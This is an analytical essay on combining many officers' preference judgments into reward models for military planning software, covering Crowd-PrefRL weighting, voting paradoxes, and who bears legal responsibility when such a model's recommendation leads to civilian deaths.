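A log that records who gave each answer can support better methods. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces them to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated the true labels and each person's error rates together. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, bring a later method of this kind to preference learning. They work at the US Army Research Laboratory, whose agenda for command posts called for learning from groups. Their system trains a simulated robot as follows:

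1. The robot tries out movements, and the software selects pairs of short clips on which its current reward models disagree.
2. Every user picks the better clip in every pair, which the software records as +1 or −1.
3. The software calculates the covariance between each pair of users, a measure of how far their answers vary together, and arranges these figures in a matrix.
4. It computes the matrix's lead eigenvector, which is the one set of weights, one per user, that best accounts for the whole pattern of covariances.
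5. It multiplies each user's answer by that user's weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total becomes the crowd's label.
6. It fits a reward model to these labels, trains the robot on it and starts again.

Officers' accuracy can be estimated from the covariances between their choices, because people who err independently can agree more often than chance only by tracking the right answer. Suppose three officers are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, and each option is the right one equally often. Under the formula in *StackingNet*, a paper on combining AI models, the covariance between two officers is the product of their values of (2 × accuracy − 1), which here are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The three covariances are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Someone who knew only these covariances could recover the first officer's value, 0.8, by taking the square root of 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08. If that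 officer picks A and the other two pick B, A wins a vote weighted by these values by 0.8 to 0.6, although B wins the majority vote.

In a large group, the lead eigenvector gives an outstanding judge too little weight. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) explains that this happens because the method's derivation assumes every judge is close to random. An officer who is right 95% of the time would get about 4.5 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, but the best ratio for independent judges is about 7.3.

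Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 random crowds at each of three sizes, 7, 11 and 15 users, with individual error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels contained fewer errors than majority-vote labels in about 90% of cases, usually by no more than four percentage points, and the gain was larger when the users' error rates differed more. The weighted labels were also better than the best single user's in nearly all cases.

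If users err independently 30% of the time, a majority vote of seven users is wrong 13% of the time and a majority vote of 15 only 5%. Because majority voting leaves so little error, removing another four percentage points by weighting the votes is worthwhile. In full training runs with 15 users, weighting removed about that much label error for one crowd and produced better movement than majority voting on all three tasks. For another crowd, the two methods labelled about equally well, and the resulting movement differed little. No people took part, and the tasks were walking and running by simulated robots.

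### A minority that vanishes

The weights can also reveal a group whose preferences differ from the majority's. In another simulation, 11 users wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, when the robot tended to do one at the expense of the other, the two groups' weights separated at around zero. Later the robot could do both, so the groups picked the same clips and their weights no longer separated. A larger test with groups of 110 and 40 users had similar results. A clustering program found both groups early in training but only one later. While it could find both, separate votes within each group gave labels with errors of about 1% for the minority and none for the majority.

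The four jumpers still preferred jumping, but the clips no longer made anyone choose between running and jumping. Officers could likewise seem to agree while every plan on offer is both quick and safe, then divide again as soon as a quicker plan would mean more deaths. A system that checks for minority preferences only on the plans it currently proposes could miss this, so it should keep asking some questions that make officers choose between speed and safety.

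The treatment of a minority after the weights have identified it is more worrying, because a negative weight makes the vote count a user's answers backwards, so that support for plan B becomes evidence for plan A. Reversing answers makes sense for someone who has mixed up the buttons, but not for an officer who puts more value on avoiding casualties. Chhan and colleagues suggest learning either a separate reward for each group or one reward that balances the groups, and leave open which is better.

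### Officers from the same school

The weighting method assumes that people err independently, but officers who learned the same doctrine from the same instructors probably don't. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) point out in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* that agreement is no longer evidence of accuracy when errors aren't independent.

Weighting officers by the lead eigenvector of their covariance matrix can fail badly when some of them make the same errors. In an extreme case, three officers from one school always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while two others, trained elsewhere, err independently and are right 80% of the time. The covariance is 1 between any two of the three, 0.36 between the other two, and 0.12 between officers from different groups. The lead eigenvector therefore gives each of the three nearly five times the weight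 of each of the better officers. The three decide every vote, so the group is right only 60% of the time. Majority voting is no more accurate here, but it doesn't involve rating the three as the most reliable officers.

Jaffe and colleagues look for clusters of judges whose answers are more correlated than their accuracy explains, and treat each cluster as several noisy copies of one source. This could keep a school from being counted three times. But they worked on problems such as a genetics competition with more than 100,000 cases, while officers might answer a few dozen questions. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which applies these methods to particle physics, still warns of severe vulnerabilities when a method neglects such dependence. Officers may also agree because they share priorities, and cluster analysis can't show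 whether those priorities are right.

Crowd-PrefRL also assumes that a majority shares one goal. Trained officers disagree enough, even about civilian deaths, that this assumption may fail on the questions where a headquarters most wants help. If it does, the weights measure how closely each officer agrees with the largest faction, and calling them reliability is misleading. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers some evidence of mixed preferences among real people. It fitted reward models to crowd workers' labels and suggests that a mixture of preferences may have made those labels hard for its single-user methods to capture.

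The requirement that every officer label every pair is a practical obstacle. At three minutes a comparison, 100 pairs would take each of 15 officers five hours, or 75 hours of staff time. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets experts label entirely different pairs, which would suit a staff working in shifts. The method learns one shared reward model together with each expert's own β, which can be positive, near zero or negative.

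Hosseini and colleagues' method still needs most of the experts to be reliable, because reversing both the reward and every expert's trust value fits the data equally well. In simulations with a reliable majority, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time. Like Crowd-PrefRL, it can reverse a dissenter's answers, and here this is by design, to get useful information from experts who are systematically wrong.

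### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even perfectly consistent officers can form an inconsistent group. Suppose three of them rank three ways of taking a town:

| Officer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northern crossing | Southern crossing | Air assault |
| 2 | Southern crossing | Air assault | Northern crossing |
| 3 | Air assault | Northern crossing | Southern crossing |

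Two of the three officers prefer the northern crossing to the southern, two prefer the southern crossing to the air assault, and two prefer the air assault to the northern crossing. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) uses the same pattern to introduce the Condorcet paradox. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three plans the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, although the officers split two to one on each.

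If the staff compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third plan always wins. Starting with the two crossings leads to the air assault, and starting with the southern crossing and the air assault leads to the northern crossing. The officer who sets the order of discussion therefore determines which plan is chosen, perhaps without knowing it.

How often majority preferences would form a cycle is uncertain. If three officers ranked three plans at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if there are no cycles. They also prove that, under a common model of random rankings, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. This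 is a much greater concern for software that generates thousands of plans than for a staff comparing three.

Real rankings are also more orderly than random ones. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), one option beat every other head to head in 86% of the elections collected, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. Some of the elections without such a winner had ties rather than cycles. Shared doctrine should make cycles rarer among officers.

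Liu and colleagues examine an alternative called Nash learning, which models the votes on each pair directly and can choose among several options at random. In the example, it would pick each plan a third of the time. A commander has no use for a random choice, but could treat the three plans as a shortlist. When one plan beats each of the others, however narrowly, Nash learning always picks that plan, and the result does not reflect the minority's preferences. With the five officers from the Borda example, it would always choose A, which two of them ranked last.

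### A lawful target, acceptable harm and no strike

Votes on reasons can conflict with votes on the decision. Suppose a strike is permissible only if the target is lawful and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, and three officers judge it like this:

| Officer | Lawful target? | Acceptable harm? | Approve the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
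| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Software that collects officers' answers on the two conditions and derives the decision from them would recommend the strike, while software that collects only their votes on the strike itself would reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces research on this problem to the "doctrinal paradox", which the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described in courts with several judges. It also describes procedures that choose the consistent set of answers closest overall to the individuals' answers. If closeness is measured by how many answers would have to change, this approach produces a three-way tie here, and two of the three tied outcomes reject the strike.

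Voting on the conditions has the advantage of producing reasons that someone can check. It is also more permissive than voting on the strike itself. An officer who approves the strike must accept both conditions, so a majority for the strike guarantees a majority for each condition, but each condition can win a majority even when most officers reject the strike.

Suppose a strike is lawful only if two conditions hold, and three officers decide by majority vote. Each officer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. When both conditions hold, voting on each condition separately approves the strike 80% of the time, while voting on the strike itself approves it 70% of the time. When only one condition holds, voting on the conditions wrongly approves the strike 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the strike. Which procedure is better depends on how much worse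 an unlawful strike is than a missed lawful one. A designer who gives officers a form with a tick-box for each condition is accepting more unlawful strikes in order to miss fewer lawful ones, even if nobody discussed that tradeoff.

These figures depend on "acceptable harm" having a right answer, which is doubtful when officers given the same facts tolerate very different numbers of deaths. In this case it would be better not to count votes yet. Two of the three officers think the strike would be unlawful, for different reasons, and each thinks the other's reason is mistaken. If officer 3 doubts the target because of an old photograph, a newer one might settle the matter. If it doesn't, the commander should at least know that most of the officers consulted objected.

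### Choosing a rule

Averaging the officers' criteria weights is simple, and if everyone accepts the same scores for each plan, it can't produce a cycle or overturn a preference that all the officers share. However, it can select a plan that is nobody's first choice. Suppose one officer gives speed a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, and another does the opposite. A fast plan scores 1 on speed and 0 on safety, a safe plan scores 0 and 1, and a third plan scores 0.6 on both. With the averaged weights, the plans score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the third plan wins. This may be a fair compromise, but the officers should be told that it is one. Averaging also gives officers a reason to exaggerate their weights, and it makes sense only if they all stated their weights by the same method, since the Finnish commanders' weights shifted so much from one method to another.

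Fuzzy hierarchical methods replace each exact judgment with a range. In *Multi-Agent System for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, Maathuis uses three software agents to represent a military adviser, a technical expert and a legal expert. They compare three cyber operations against a terrorist group that plans to use a cargo ship carrying chemical agents. The first would cut a port's power, the second would disable the civilian pump station that supplies the ship's fuel, and the third would send the ship off course with false navigation signals. The system averages the agents' judgments on six criteria and scores the operations 22.9%, 41.8% and 35.3% respectively, so disabling the pump station ranks first.

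The ranges capture vagueness in each expert's judgment, but averaging them hides disagreement between experts. If one expert's range runs from 1 to 3 and another's from 7 to 9, the average runs from 4 to 6, just as it would if both had said 4 to 6. Proportionality is only one of the six criteria, so a plan can make up for a poor score on it with good scores on stealth or surprise. A lawyer who thinks a plan is illegal needs a veto, but averaging treats the lawyer's view as one of three judgments on that single criterion. Maathuis reports that small changes in the judgments left the ranking stable, but this doesn't address either problem.

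Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, avoid asking officers for weights while simulations are running, because there would be far too many choices. Instead, they calculate the weights from how much each ethical measure, such as risk to troops, varies across simulated situations. The commander approves the measures beforehand and picks from a few options at the end. They accept that these weights differ from a person's view of what matters, and the difference could be large. One of their formulas also contradicts their stated aim. They want a measure to count for less if it varies equally under every plan, but equal variation gives the highest entropy, and the formula makes weight proportional to entropy, so that measure gets the most weight. The commander may never see a plan that such weights screen out.

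Weighting officers' judgments by rank or expertise suits a military staff better than equal votes, since the commander has the authority to decide. Madison and colleagues suggest weighting feedback by expertise or by the quality of each person's input. But a single weight per officer is too crude. If a colonel's vote counts for five and four captains' votes count for one each, the captains can never change the result. Weights should also depend on the question. An engineer's judgment should count for more on whether a bridge will hold tanks, but no more than anyone else's on how many casualties the crossing is worth.

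It would make more sense for the system to weight judgments of fact by expertise, take priorities from the commander, and treat legal objections as limits that no score can outweigh. This requires asking officers what they expect to happen as well as which plan they prefer. It also lets the system use facts that only a minority of officers know. If two of the ten officers have seen that the ford is flooded, the system should tell the other eight and ask them again, instead of recording a vote of eight to two.

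If a headquarters keeps a separate model for each officer, it can choose the rule for combining their judgments later. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes this idea for text labels. A program can learn the majority's answer directly, or it can predict each person's answer and then combine the predictions. With the second approach, a headquarters could change its rule without retraining, or predict who would object to a new plan. This approach requires enough data on every officer, but a shared model with a few parameters for each officer requires less.

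The simplest option is to show the commander how the officers split and why, for example that six prefer A and four prefer B because they expect the bridge to be mined. A staff with an afternoon to plan can use this detail, and it is more informative than any average. Junior officers may stop dissenting if the display names them, so it might need to give reasons without names. A ship's crew under attack has no time to consider a split, so the officers have to resolve their disagreements before the ship sails, and the commander has to decide which priorities the software will use.

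## Who answers for a recommendation built from many officers' judgments

If a strike kills civilians, an investigator may ask the commander why it went ahead. Commanders who set the software's priorities themselves can explain them, but they will find it harder to explain a ranking that reflects the priorities of dozens of other officers, some of whom have left the service. The laws of war impose duties on people who plan attacks and people who command forces, but they have no rule about officers whose past choices trained a model.

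### The duties of those who plan an attack

*Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack." Under Article 57, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians as far as feasible. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts the ban on excessive harm as binding customary law.

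Quéguiner, writing in the Red Cross's law journal, argues that rules using words such as "feasible" and "excessive" are still clear standards of conduct, and that their wording is flexible because misjudgements are inevitable. A wrong estimate is therefore not automatically a breach.

Article 57 also limits how software may rank targets. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose destroying either of two bridges would delay the enemy by a day. Attacking the northern bridge would probably kill four civilians and use two missiles, while attacking the southern one would probably kill one civilian and use six. A model trained on officers who were short of missiles might rank the northern bridge first, although the rule favours the southern one. Giving civilian deaths more weight would correct this ranking,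 but no fixed weight guarantees compliance in every case. So this rule, like the one that medics must treat patients by urgency, has to be a constraint on the ranking that is separate from the model's weights.

### Command responsibility and the limits of delegation

Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets out the doctrine of command responsibility. It makes military commanders liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this causal link is necessary, but the Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* says the treaty's text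 requires it. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient. They must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them, according to the text in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*.

Command responsibility doesn't fit a model's bad recommendation well, because a model isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A commander who approves an unlawful strike has made the decision personally. Article 8 of the same treaty makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. Command responsibility matters more one level up, for example if a general learns that a headquarters is approving criminal strikes on the software's advice and does nothing.

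Military doctrine assigns responsibility more broadly than criminal law does. US Army officers learn that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* describes authority under the laws of war as always carrying responsibility. In the foreword to Finney and Klug's *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (2016), an Army anthology, Lieutenant General Robert Brown writes that a staff's plan will usually differ from the commander's ideal one. If the plan still falls within the commander's intent, the commander "assumes and underwrites" the risk that the difference creates. If it falls outside, the commander has to coach the staff until they produce one that fits.

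A commander can answer for the staff's recommendations because the commander set the intent and can question the staff. When a model ranks plans by other officers' priorities, the commander may be taking responsibility for a ranking based on priorities that differ from their own in ways nobody has described.

### What US policy covers

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Senior officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms change so much that the approval no longer covers them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that changes due to machine learning also require new testing.

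These rules would suit a model that learns from officers, but the directive applies only to weapon systems. It therefore appears not to cover software that ranks plans in a headquarters, although it would cover the same ranking function inside a weapon. Legal scholars have also concentrated on weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that decision support has received comparatively little attention.

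The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader. The "traceable" principle calls for auditable methods and data sources in all of the department's AI, but it doesn't specify who must check a planning model or when.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published the update. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it links the steps from finding a target to striking it, which could bring targeting software under the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego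 (2026) worried that the update might weaken existing protections, and asked the department how it would reduce the risks if it curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The memorandum holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties, but that clause doesn't mention targeting. Another clause is meant to stop companies from materially modifying military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. It could prevent a contractor from quietly retraining a planning model, but a commander still might not know whose choices the model had learned from.

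### The reasonable military commander

After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its 2000 report found proportionality easy to state but hard to apply. An army obviously can't bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and it can bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For harder cases, the committee left open how to weigh lives against military advantage, what to count, over what period and area, and how much danger commanders must expose their own troops to in order to spare civilians.

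The committee proposed leaving the relative values to the "reasonable military commander". It thought commanders with different doctrine, combat experience or national histories would agree in many clear cases but not always in close ones. In one incident the committee reviewed, a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge and hit a passenger train that had appeared at the last moment. It then dropped a second bomb on the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people were killed. The committee's own members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

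A model trained on many past officers' judgments could seem a good substitute for this imaginary commander. A court needs evidence of what a reasonable commander would do, and 40 judgments recorded before anyone knew the outcome may be better evidence than one retired general's testimony afterwards. Averaging also reduces the influence of any one officer's eccentricities. And Article 57 can be read as prescribing an analysis without requiring a person to perform it, so a model that did the analysis as well as a commander might satisfy the rule.

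However, what officers usually do may not be reasonable. In *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US negligence case, tugboat owners who had not supplied working radios lost their appeal even though few others in the trade supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can fall behind. Officers from one school can likewise share a mistake. Averages also differ between armies, as the American and Israeli officers' answers about civilian deaths did, and the averages don't show which army is right.

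An average also hides the range of opinion that the committee expected. Suppose 20 officers would accept at most two civilian deaths to destroy a certain headquarters, and another 20 would accept ten. A model using the average limit of six would allow a strike expected to kill five civilians, which half the officers consider excessive, and reject one expected to kill eight, which the other half would accept. Both strikes are close cases by the committee's standard.

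Some critics object to using a number at all. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that replacing qualitative judgments with statistical inference erodes people's capacity to apply the law, which could gradually weaken protection for civilians. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the reliance on numbers in targeting to the Vietnam War and warns that it could normalise civilian harm. Both describe a risk, but neither shows that unaided commanders judge proportionality better. Their strongest point is that, legally, proportionality depends on the advantage and harm expected from the particular attack, which the officers who trained the model never saw.

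The officers' judgments would still be useful as a warning. If 40 officers chosen at random all rejected a strike, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of similar officers would accept it. A commander who wanted to go ahead would then need a very good reason. Unanimous approval is weaker evidence that a strike is lawful, since officers can share a bias or lack the same information.

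### One approved plan

Suppose a brigade commander has 20 minutes to choose between two ways of destroying an enemy artillery headquarters in a town. Under plan A, the brigade strikes immediately and probably kills 12 civilians. Under plan B, it waits three hours for a smaller weapon and probably kills three, but the enemy's guns keep firing in the meantime. The software ranks A first. The commander approves it, and 14 civilians die.

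The model learned from 2,000 choices that 40 officers made in exercises, 50 each. Nine of the officers have since retired. Most exercises took place in open country, so only 60 of the 2,000 choices were between plans with different numbers of civilian deaths. The fitting procedure keeps a weight close to zero unless the data give strong evidence for a larger one, so civilian deaths barely affected the ranking.

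| Person | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The forecasts for both plans and the state of the battle | Whether to strike, and how |
| Contributing officers | Their reasons for their choices in the exercises | Their own answers |
| Officer who selected them | Who they were and which exercises they had done | Who was on the panel and which exercises counted |
| Developer | How few choices involved civilian deaths | The fitting procedure and the display |
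| Approving authority | The model's overall test score of 85% | Whether the army could use the model in towns |

The overall test score did not show the problem. If the model correctly predicted only half of the choices involving civilian deaths but 86% of the others, its overall accuracy would still be about 85%. The approving authority could have found the problem by asking for separate scores for these two groups of choices. The developer knew that the data on civilian deaths were thin but displayed the ranking without a warning. The selecting officer could have included exercises set in towns.

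The contributing officers have the least to answer for. They didn't plan or decide on this attack, so Article 57 doesn't make them responsible for it, and they may not have known that anyone would use their answers this way. It is also hard to argue that any one of them caused the result. Suppose A leads B by 0.20 points, and removing any one officer's choices changes the lead by at most 0.03. A would still lead without that officer's choices, although removing those of all nine retired officers might reverse the ranking. An officer who deliberately gave false answers would be more culpable, even if the ranking would have been the same without those answers.

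The commander didn't know about the model's flaw but knew that plan A would probably kill nine more civilians. The legal questions were whether waiting was feasible and whether 12 deaths would be excessive relative to the expected advantage, and the ranking didn't settle either one. The decision may be defensible if the commander concluded that another three hours of shelling would kill far more people. But the model's flaw is not much of an excuse if the commander chose A because it was at the top of the list.

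### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued for judging each person by their own contribution, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. He would excuse ignorance only if the person couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. By this standard, the developer and the approving authority are both at fault in the invented case, since the developer knew about the weakness and the authority could easily have discovered it.

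In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a responsibility gap. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what a machine will do, nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. The invented case isn't an example of this gap, because the relevant knowledge existed, although no one person had all of it. An hour with the training data would have revealed the problem.

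A responsibility gap is more plausible if the software keeps retraining on commanders' approvals during a war. By the day of the strike, it might be using weights that nobody had examined or could have predicted. Whoever let it learn without checks would still be answerable for taking that risk. But risking unknown harm is a different wrong from choosing to kill 12 civilians for a three-hour gain. The victims' families may have no one to blame for the choice itself, so part of Matthias's gap would remain.

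### Whether the commander can answer for everything

One reply to both problems is that the commander who approves the plan is fully answerable, regardless of who shaped the recommendation. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states that the law binds the people who use a system, and that they remain accountable for determining whether their attacks are lawful. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, likewise cites the view that software can inform legally required decisions but should never replace human judgment.

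There are good arguments for this reply. Commanders have always relied on intelligence and plans from people they have never met. Holding them answerable gives them a reason to check a recommendation before approving it, and gives investigators a place to start. It needn't excuse anyone else, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A commander can be fully answerable for approving plan A while the developer is fully answerable for leaving out the warning.

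The reply is weaker when the commander has little time. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by another country's model. That country's analysts have spent 16 hours preparing the case, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. Even if that figure is accurate and refers to the target's identity, about six in every hundred such targets would be misidentified. The figure also does not measure whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

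As the article notes, commanders can reject a recommendation. Refusal is a real option when the target can wait, but a captain who refuses to fire at an incoming missile may lose the ship. Refusal also becomes less likely when quick approvals are routine. The article cites reports that Israeli personnel approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military described the published figures as "baseless in fact" and Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, so the 20-second figure remains disputed.

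Shortening the time also makes guilt harder to prove. Criminal liability depends on what the commander knew or, for crimes by subordinates, should have known, and a person can't learn much in 90 seconds. An army that insists the commander is fully responsible may find that no court can convict the commander and no inquiry examines anyone else. Thompson similarly warned that leaders can "take responsibility" as a ritual that ends the discussion of who did what. The people who decided that 90 seconds was enough should have to justify that decision too.

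Finding out the reasons behind a recommendation is a separate problem that more time doesn't necessarily solve. A commander can ask a staff officer why plan A is better and tell from the answer if the officer has forgotten the town. With a simple model, the commander can inspect the weights but can't learn from them why 40 officers made the choices that produced them. Geairon, in a March 2026 post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, argues that these systems leave the legal rules unchanged but change what decision-makers can foresee and compare. This can increase a commander's responsibility as well as reduce it. A commander who has seen a forecast of 12 deaths can't claim they were unforeseeable, but may never think about a harm the software leaves out.

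The reply is therefore convincing when a commander has hours to decide and a staff to question. When the commander has only seconds, it is fair only if they examined the model's priorities beforehand and had a realistic chance to reject its advice.

### Making the judgments traceable

Most proposed remedies would give commanders or investigators information they now lack. The simplest is a record of the model's version, the choices it learned from and the people who made them. Developers could also refit the model in advance, leaving out each officer in turn and then groups such as the retired officers, and score each new plan with every version. With 40 officers and a simple model, this would take little computing time. The commander would see a warning if removing a group changed the top plan. In the invented case, however, the most useful record would have been a simple count showing that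 only 60 of the 2,000 choices involved different numbers of civilian deaths.

The article on The Cove proposes flagging recommendations from models that are partner-provided, recently updated or of unknown origin. The flag wouldn't stop a strike, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a review afterwards. If officers' names are recorded, those who expect a court to read their answers may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Storing the names separately and releasing them only to investigators would reduce this problem but not remove it.

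Showing dissent works less well when the officers are absent. The software could only predict how the 40 officers would split between two plans they had never seen, and a commander could easily mistake that prediction for a vote on whether plan A is lawful. Even a real vote could mislead, because a panel can accept each condition for a strike by majority vote while most of its members reject the strike itself.

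A named senior officer could approve the training panel, after checking that it included people from different schools and that enough of the exercises involved civilians. That officer would then be answerable for the selection, which may otherwise look like a technical detail. Coalitions would need approval from each country. According to The Cove's article, when Australian commanders serve with partners, they in practice work to whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool.

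Expiry after rotation would remove officers' choices once they had left. In the invented case, dropping the nine retired officers would widen the model's margins of error by only about 14%, if all the officers' choices were equally informative. But it makes more sense to let only their priorities expire and keep the facts the model learned from their choices. A new commander could then review, change and sign the weights on taking over, much as the Finnish commanders set weights before their operations. This remedy best supports the claim that the commander is answerable, because the priorities become the commander's own.

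Lawyers could review the model as well as the individual strikes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires countries to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and the Australian article proposes a further review when decision support software is updated, retrained or replaced. A model that learned every day would need constant review, so it would be more practical to freeze it between reviews and test each new version on the same cases, including some in which the plans differ only in civilian deaths.

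For individual strikes, the article suggests five questions for the legal officer, which in its 90-second scenario would leave six seconds for each. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. This is a good question because it keeps the software's ranking out of the legal finding. None of the five is about whose priorities produced the recommendation, and the officer could not answer that in six seconds.

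In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for after-action reports and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Such boards could establish what each person knew if the records existed. They should also examine a random sample of strikes that seemed to go well, because a plan that a commander approves without reading will sometimes succeed.
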